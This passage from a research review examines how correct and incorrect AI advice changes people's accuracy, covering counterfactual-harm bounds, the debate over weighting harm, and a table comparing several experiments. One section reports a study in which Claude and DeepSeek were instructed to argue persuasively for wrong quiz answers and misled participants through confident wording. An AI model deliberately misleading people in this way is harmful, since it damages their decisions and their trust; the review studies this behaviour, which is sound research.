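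For this to work, the researcher must measure the trait in both groups before anyone sees advice. Shaw and Nave measured traits after the puzzles, so participants' reported trust in AI may partly reflect how they had just used the chatbot. When the chatbot was wrong, people who scored one standard deviation higher on a short intelligence test had about twice the odds of answering correctly. People who reported one standard deviation more trust in AI had about a third of the odds. More intelligent people probably also do better alone, so the intelligence result does not show that wrong advice harmed them less.

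Even a well-measured subgroup average does not show how the advice affected each member. The 20-point fall in the experts' accuracy could mean that the advice misled 20% of them and left the rest unaffected, or that it misled 25% and corrected 5%. It could also mean that the advice made every expert somewhat more likely to err. Liang and Wu make the same point about a drug that helps a group of patients on average but harms some of them.

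An employer might respond by giving the AI only to novices. On these averages, this is the better choice because it raises overall accuracy from 60% to 70%. By Kallus's formula, though, up to 15% of people could still do better under the opposite arrangement. They would be novices whom the advice misleads and experts whom it would have corrected. The true figure could also be zero. Measuring more traits may lower the maximum, but it would reach zero only if the traits predicted each person's answer with certainty in at least one of the two conditions, with or without advice.

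### Counting answers and counting people

When each person answers many questions, the shares count answers rather than people. In Shaw and Nave's study, wrong advice reduced the number of correct answers by an average of one for every seven questions on which the chatbot was wrong. Most participants may have lost a correct answer now and then, or a few may have lost nearly all the answers they would have got right, so the average does not show that the advice misled one person in seven.

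To say something about people, the researcher must compare whole scores. Suppose each person answers two AI-wrong items, with the following results.

| Number correct | Unaided group | Assisted group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 40% |
| 1 | 30% | 40% |
| 2 | 50% | 20% |

Accuracy falls from 65% alone to 40% with advice, a net loss of 25% of all answers. But 50% of people get both items right alone and only 20% do with advice, so at least 30% of people must score lower with it. At most 80% do. Gabriel and colleagues give such limits for outcomes with several levels. When each person answers only one item, the share of people who gain minus the share who lose equals the difference in accuracy. This doesn't hold for scores across several items, because someone who loses two correct answers still counts as one person.

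These limits apply to people's total scores. If the advice causes someone to get one question wrong and corrects their error on another, their total is the same as it would have been without the advice, so they do not count as someone whose score fell.

To find out whether the AI helps a particular person, a researcher can give that person a long series of questions and provide advice on a random half. The difference in accuracy between the halves estimates the average effect of the advice on that person, provided that using the AI does not change the person's unaided answers. But even if each half includes 100 questions that the AI gets wrong, the margin of error for those questions is about 14 percentage points for someone who answers about half of them correctly. The result would still not show which answers the advice changed.

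### Should unobservable harm affect decisions?

If changing a right answer to a wrong one is exactly as bad as changing a wrong answer to a right one is good, only the difference in accuracy matters when choosing whether to use the AI. People who think causing a mistake is worse than failing to prevent one would also need to know the share of answers that the AI changes from right to wrong. No experiment can reveal that share, and statisticians disagree about whether anyone should base decisions on such a number. They have mostly debated this question in medicine.

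In a standard example from this debate, 49% of patients recover with a drug and 21% without it. So between 28% and 49% of patients would recover only with the drug, and between 0% and 21% only without it. Scott Mueller and the computer scientist Judea Pearl argue that doctors should consider both shares. Kallus agrees that harm to individuals matters, partly for reasons of fairness, and writes that a change with no average effect "cannot in earnest be called 'harmless.'"

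Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call Mueller and Pearl's approach "dangerously misguided" because giving the drug to all such patients produces the most recoveries, so any rule that sometimes withholds it must leave more people ill. They also doubt that there is a fact about what would have happened to a patient under the other treatment, unless the world is fully deterministic. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) adds that when the outcome is death, policies that give extra weight to individual harm will generally let more people die. This objection is strong if the number of deaths is all that matters, but people who give harm extra weight reject that premise.

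*Russian roulette* (2024) tries to show that the extra weight leads to absurd choices. Someone must play with either a gun that kills one time in six or one that kills one time in seven. Suppose a life saved by choosing the safer gun counts half as much as a life saved by choosing the other. If the two guns' results are independent, the safer gun saves someone whom the other would have killed in 6 of 42 cases, and kills someone whom the other would have spared in 5 of 42. Halving the six gives three, which is less than five, so the rule favors the more dangerous gun. The paper proposes treating each person's outcome as a chance of survival, rather than a fixed fact, before weighing the options.

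Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that giving extra weight to harm can be reasonable in another setting with the same numbers. They imagine a judge who can release a defendant or demand cash bail. Bail would prevent a new arrest in 14% of cases and cause one in 12%. A judge might reasonably choose release, because bail is a use of state power and the judge would be responsible for the harm it causes. Koch and colleagues prove that such preferences satisfy the usual axioms of rational choice if they cover what would happen under every option, not only what does happen. They also argue that the remedy in *Russian roulette* is ambiguous and, under mild conditions, removes all the extra weight on harm.

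AI advice seems closer to the bail example than to the guns. A hospital that introduces an AI may be responsible for a diagnostic error the AI causes in a way that it isn't for one its doctors would have made anyway. But the patient is equally ill in both cases, so it isn't obvious that the hospital's responsibility should matter more than the number of correct diagnoses.

*Counterfactual Harm* (2025) warns that comparing options by how many people each one harms can also produce a circular ranking when outcomes have more than two levels. Suppose assistant A gives three equally common types of people scores of 3, 2 and 1, B gives them 1, 3 and 2, and C gives them 2, 1 and 3. The average score is 2 with each assistant, but switching from A to C, from C to B or from B back to A lowers the scores of two-thirds of people. Koch and colleagues accept that some ranking methods have this flaw, and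 describe one that does not.

Some of the disagreement has little practical effect. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, argue that the two approaches always agree about when harm is present. This fits the limits derived above, in which the minimum changed-to-wrong share exceeds zero only when some recognisable group of people or questions does worse on average with advice. Comparing averages group by group would reveal the same harm. The two sides can still disagree about harm that the data allow but do not prove.

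Even then, a range may be enough to settle a decision. Watson and Beckers consider a doctor who wants the share of patients helped to be more than three times the share harmed. In the drug example, this means the drug must harm fewer than 14% of patients, but the trial results are consistent with harm to as many as 21%. Adding invented records of patients who chose their own treatment lowers the maximum to 16%. Also assuming that the drug never reduces anyone's chance of recovery lowers it to 11.5%. This is below 14%, so the treatment is justified even though the exact share harmed remains unknown.

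The same test applies to the earlier forecast for a version of Shaw and Nave's chatbot that is right 90% of the time. This version would raise accuracy by about 21 points, but under the basic limits it could spoil up to 31% of all answers while rescuing 52%. In that worst case, it is worth having only for someone who thinks a spoiled answer is less than 1.7 times as bad as a rescued one is good. If the chatbot's availability doesn't affect answers until people consult it, it spoils at most 6% of answers and rescues at least 4.5 for each one it spoils. The third group proposed earlier, whose chatbot declines to answer, could not fully test that assumption, because availability might spoil some people's answers and improve others' without changing the average.

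## What experiments with an unaided group have found

In Shaw and Nave's first study, the error rate was 25 points lower than the unaided group's when the advice was right and 14 points higher when it was wrong. In other experiments with an unaided group, the reduction ranged from almost zero to 32 points, and the increase from zero to 46. These results differ partly because people did better alone in some experiments than in others, which left fewer errors for advice to correct.

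### Arguing for the right answer or the wrong one

Liu, Salvi and colleagues also assigned right and wrong advice at random, but had a persuader deliver it. In their first study, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions covering trivia, illusions and forecasts. Of these, 180 worked alone. The others chatted about each question with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant who earned money for persuading them. For each question, the researchers chose at random whether the persuader would argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers. Those with a partner knew only that it might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

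People working alone answered 70.2% of questions correctly. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55.1% when Claude argued for the wrong one. Claude therefore corrected 12.2 points of error and caused 15.1, with margins of error of about four and five points respectively. Human persuaders corrected 7.8 points and caused the same number. A follow-up study used DeepSeek v3 and replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. Accuracy was 75.3% for people working alone, 83.6% with right advice and 57.8% with wrong advice, so the advice corrected 8.3 points of error and caused 17.5.

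Measured in percentage points, both models look better at misleading people than at helping them, but the researchers note that people who score 70% alone can lose more points than they can gain. Measured as shares, Claude removed 41% of the errors people would have made alone and 22% of their successes.

These results are better evidence about deliberate manipulation than about ordinary errors. Claude was told to mislead people, and it argued for every assigned answer. The researchers link part of its advantage over human persuaders to words such as "absolutely" and "completely", whereas an AI that makes an honest mistake may hedge. Honest mistakes also tend to fall on questions that people find hard, while the wrong answers here were spread across easy and hard questions. Even for manipulation, the size of the harm depends on the length of the quiz, since people became about 1.6 points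 less likely to accept Claude's wrong answers with each additional question.

### Tasks that people can already do

When a task is easy, there are almost no errors for correct advice to fix. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked 169 students to diagnose an invented disease by judging whether images of made-up tissue samples contained more dark cells or more light ones. About half saw a supposed AI's verdict above each of the 60 images. The verdict was right on 50 images and wrong on the other ten, which were the ones with 40% dark cells.

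On those ten images, students with the AI made 2.21 errors on average and students without it made 0.69. The wrong verdicts raised the error rate by about 15 percentage points, plus or minus about eight. (A table in the same paper gives error rates of 19% and 6%, which would make the increase 13 points.) On the other 50 images, both groups were almost always right.

The researchers excluded anyone who got more than 30 of the 60 images wrong. Because the AI affects who passes, this rule could make the unaided group look too good, but they excluded only two people under all their rules combined. Even if both had belonged to the unaided group and got all ten critical images wrong, including them would have raised the group's average only from 0.69 errors to 0.91.

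A more serious weakness is that the AI made the same mistake ten times, so the experiment cannot show how much harm a different mistake would do. Even the same mistake had varying effects. In two further experiments with online participants, the wrong verdicts caused 29 and 30 points of error.

The last of these experiments also shows why the unaided group should not have used the AI beforehand. Everyone judged 40 images with the AI and 40 without it, and the researchers randomly assigned which came first. People who began without the AI got 7% of the critical images wrong, then 37% with it. People who began with the AI also got 37% wrong, and still got 33% wrong without it afterwards. Using those later answers as the baseline would put the errors caused by the AI at 4 percentage points instead of 30.

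### What remains after the AI is gone

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested whether a warning could prevent this. In their third experiment, 243 people did a similar task, but the AI was now wrong on the images with 60% dark cells. One group with the AI first read a warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes, and another group with the AI did not. The unaided group also read the warning.

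| Share of images people got wrong | AI, with warning | AI, no warning | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% dark cells (AI wrong) | 32% | 35% | 4% |
| 40% dark cells (AI right) | 5% | 3% | 13% |
| The four easier kinds (AI right) | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 60% dark cells, after losing the AI | 15% | 24% | 6% |

When the AI was wrong, its advice added 28 points of error for people who saw the warning and 31 for people who didn't. The advice also seems to have removed eight to ten points of error on the images with 40% dark cells, but only about two points on average across all the images the AI got right. Since the AI was right on five images out of six, people who used it without the warning did about three points worse overall than people with no AI.

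Even the small benefit may have come from people learning to repeat the AI's verdict, rather than from right advice improving their judgment. The AI gave the same verdict on images with 60% dark cells and images with 40%. Anyone who learned to give that verdict whenever an image looked nearly balanced would make more errors on the 60% images and fewer on the 40% images. Two results from after the AI was removed fit this explanation. People who had used it still made somewhat fewer errors than the unaided group on the 40% images. They also gave that verdict more often than the unaided group on images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no right answer.

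Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced the tendency to repeat the AI's mistake later, because only the group without a warning still made significantly more errors than the unaided group. That comparison does not show that the groups with and without a warning differed from each other. The difference between them was nine points, with a margin of error of about nine, and it was not significant in the paper's own test.

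The evidence that warnings help while people are using the AI is also mixed. In the second experiment, which had no unaided group, people made errors on about 17% of the images the AI got wrong with the same warning and 30% without it. In the third experiment, which repeated the comparison, the error rates were 32% and 35%. In the first experiment, students who read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong made errors on 13% of these images, while students who read nothing about its accuracy made errors on 29%. Students who read that 80% of the recommendations were correct made errors on 20%, which was not clearly different from either group.

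### Showing a verdict, a delay or only the evidence

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) used an unaided group to test different ways of presenting AI advice. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal and chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some designs showed its suggestion immediately with an explanation. Others used cognitive forcing, which made people answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the suggestion.

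When the AI was wrong, people working alone chose correctly 49% of the time, compared with 8% of the time for those who saw explanations immediately and 27% for those with cognitive forcing. Wrong advice therefore caused 41 percentage points of error with immediate explanations and 22 with cognitive forcing. The paper doesn't report accuracy separately for the questions the AI got right, but it can be estimated from the overall figures. Unaided accuracy on these questions was about 40%, and correct advice removed about 32 points of error with immediate explanations and 27 with cognitive forcing.

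These estimates explain why the two approaches led to almost the same overall accuracy. Cognitive forcing reduced induced errors by 19 points on a quarter of the questions, but it also reduced corrected errors by about five points on the other three-quarters. With a more accurate AI, cognitive forcing would lead to lower overall accuracy than the other approach, if people responded to the advice in the same way.

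Buçinca and colleagues also separated errors that copied the AI from errors that did not.

| Answers when the AI was wrong | Immediate explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8% | 27% |
| Same wrong ingredient as the AI | 64% | 48% |
| Another wrong ingredient | 27% | 26% |

The AI did not induce all of the copied errors, because some people would have been wrong without it. With immediate explanations, 64% of answers copied the AI's mistake, but accuracy was only 41 percentage points lower than among people working alone, who chose a wrong ingredient 51% of the time. Separating copied errors from other mistakes is still useful because it shows that cognitive forcing worked by reducing copying, while the share of other mistakes hardly changed.

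The unaided figures may be somewhat too high. The researchers excluded 49 of the 260 participants for repeatedly choosing ingredients that were not on the plate. The AI listed the ingredients it recognised, which could have kept some careless participants from being excluded. Each participant also worked under two designs, so some of the unaided answers came from people who had just used the AI.

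A newer experiment, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), found a way of presenting advice that seems to have helped without doing harm. Participants checked whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An unaided group did its own research online, and nine other groups, averaging about 72 people each, did the same but also saw different parts of an AI fact-checker's work. The main analysis covers 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident. The AI judged 60.5% of them correctly.

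One group saw only the AI's search results and selected quotations, without its reasoning or verdict. Accuracy was 79.3%, against 71.3% unaided, on sentences the AI judged correctly, and 64.0% against 61.5% on the others. The evidence thus corrected eight points of error and induced none, since the second difference could be due to chance. (These figures imply an unaided accuracy of about 67% overall, but the paper gives 69.3%, so the true benefit may be smaller.)

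When people saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts as well as the evidence, their accuracy on the sentences the AI judged correctly rose to 86%, a gain almost twice as large as with evidence alone. But they did significantly worse than the unaided group on the sentences the AI misjudged, and the overall improvement was not significant.

The group that saw only evidence never saw the wrong verdict, and some of the quotations may have pointed to the right answer, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people can resist wrong advice if they see the evidence for it. The researchers also drew each group from a separate part of their participant pool, so the comparison is reliable only if those parts were similar.

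Xu and colleagues likewise found no induced errors when people saw two suggested answers, although 61.0% of participants adopted the AI's suggestion when it was wrong. The researchers interpret this adoption rate as overreliance. But adopting a wrong answer does not reduce accuracy if the person would have been wrong anyway, and the published figures imply that unaided people answered only about 19% of these questions correctly.

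### Expertise and practice

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested whether experts ignore bad advice on their own subject, using 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The paper circulated as a working paper from September 2023 and, according to Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026), appeared in *Organization Science* in March 2026.

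The researchers gave 373 of the consultants a business case designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. The consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The right answer depended on details in the case's interviews, although its spreadsheet seemed to contain everything necessary. Of the consultants who worked alone, 84.5% recommended the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those with access to GPT-4 and 60.0% of those who also received a short training on how to use it.

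Access to AI therefore raised the error rate by about 14 percentage points without the training and 25 with it, each with a margin of about ten points. The training may have increased errors, but the difference between the two groups could be due to chance (p = 0.08). According to the abstract, consultants with AI were 19% less likely to be correct, but 19 is the average difference in percentage points. Graders who didn't know the right answer also rated the recommendations written with AI as more coherent and persuasive, so a manager might not have noticed the extra errors.

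The harm comes from a single case, which the researchers chose because the AI would probably fail and consultants would probably succeed, so it does not show how often an employer would encounter such cases. The experiment also provides no figure for corrected errors. The other 385 consultants developed ideas for a new shoe, a task within GPT-4's abilities, and graders scored their work from 1 to 10. The average was 4.4 without AI and 5.7 with it. This is a large improvement, but a shoe design has no right answer, so these scores cannot go into the same formula as the results from the business case.

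The consultants' loss shows that expertise does not reliably protect people from wrong AI advice, but it does not show whether expertise helps. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with people recruited online on decisions about tutoring. On questions where the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestions made more errors than a control group. Among those who saw only the AI's label, tutors were wrong on 66.0% of these questions and online participants on 75.5%. The paper calls this a difference in overreliance, but the gap does not show that tutors were harder to mislead, because they probably know more about tutoring and would make fewer errors without the AI.

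Practice can also change the effect of advice. When Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of participants, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence that had helped before no longer made a clear difference, and the full display with verdicts and confidence scores now lowered accuracy on the difficult sentences. This is consistent with people having learned to find the evidence themselves. But the researchers did not assign practice at random, and the people who kept taking part may have been better at the task from the start.

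### Incentives

Paying people for correct answers does not consistently change how much wrong advice harms them. In Study 2 by Marcoccia and colleagues, when no money was at stake, the AI that was nearly always wrong made people miss 64% of the questions they would have answered correctly alone. When people gained or lost money on each answer, the figure was 48%, and they also sought advice less often. In Shaw and Nave's third study, the share of correct answers lost was almost the same with bonuses and feedback (29%) as without them (28%).

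The penalty may explain the difference. Marcoccia and colleagues' participants lost money for a wrong answer and could avoid that risk by saying "I don't know", while Shaw and Nave's participants only missed a bonus if they were wrong. The two experiments also used different questions and AIs, so testing this explanation would require an experiment that varied only the penalty.

### Comparing the results

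Differences in unaided accuracy are the clearest reason the results vary. People working alone got only about 28% of Marcoccia and colleagues' film questions right, so wrong advice could turn few correct answers into errors. The vehicle choice in Spatharioti and colleagues' experiment was easy with ordinary search, and an AI that was often mistaken lowered accuracy by 46 points. But difficulty does not determine the result, since the consultants and the students judging tissue images also did well alone, and their accuracy fell by only about 15 points.

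These figures shouldn't be used to rank AI systems or types of users, because the experiments differed in several ways. The AI was wrong on between one in six and one in four images in Vicente and Matute's experiments, half of the questions in the persuasion experiment and nearly all of the questions in Marcoccia and colleagues' studies. People may treat advice differently if they notice how often it fails. Some researchers invented the mistakes, others selected questions that a particular model got wrong, and the studies by Jain and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues used questions on which the AI was unsure. Some participants had to see the advice, while others could ignore the chatbot entirely. Several of the models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now far behind the best available ones. Results from these older models can show how people respond to a wrong answer, but not how often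 they would receive one today.

The table gives corrected and induced errors in percentage points. A negative value for induced errors means people did better with the advice on AI-wrong items, and a dash means no comparable figure is available. Where two unaided accuracies appear, the first is for AI-right items and the second for AI-wrong items.

| Experiment | Unaided accuracy | Corrected errors | Induced errors | Main weakness |
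|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, first study | 46% | 25 | 14 | Seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer |
| Liu, Salvi and colleagues, Claude | 70% | 12 | 15 | The AI deliberately misled people |
| The same, human persuaders | 70% | 8 | 8 | The persuaders deliberately misled people |
| The same, DeepSeek | 75% | 8 | 18 | The AI deliberately misled people |
| Vicente and Matute (2023), first experiment | 99%, 93% | about 0 | 15 | One mistake repeated ten times |
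| Vicente and Matute (2026), no warning | 97%, 96% | 2 | 31 | One mistake repeated ten times |
| The same, with warning | 97%, 96% | 2 | 28 | One mistake repeated ten times |
| Buçinca and colleagues, immediate explanation | 40%, 49% | 32 | 41 | Exclusions based on the task itself |
| The same, cognitive forcing | 40%, 49% | 27 | 22 | Exclusions based on the task itself |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues, GPT-4 | –, 84% | – | 14 | One case, chosen because the AI fails on it |
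| The same, GPT-4 with training | –, 84% | – | 25 | One case, chosen because the AI fails on it |
| Jain and colleagues, evidence only | 71%, 62% | 8 | −3 | People never saw the wrong verdict |
| Xu and colleagues, two suggestions | 28% overall | 17 | −5 | The second suggestion may have been right |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, Study 2, no money | 28% | – | 18 | Six questions, with an AI chosen for its failures |
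| DeVerna and colleagues, forced fact checks | – | none clear | 13 | Only four true headlines labelled false |
| Spatharioti and colleagues, first experiment | 92%, 93% (with ordinary search) | 3 | 46 | One question on which the AI often failed |
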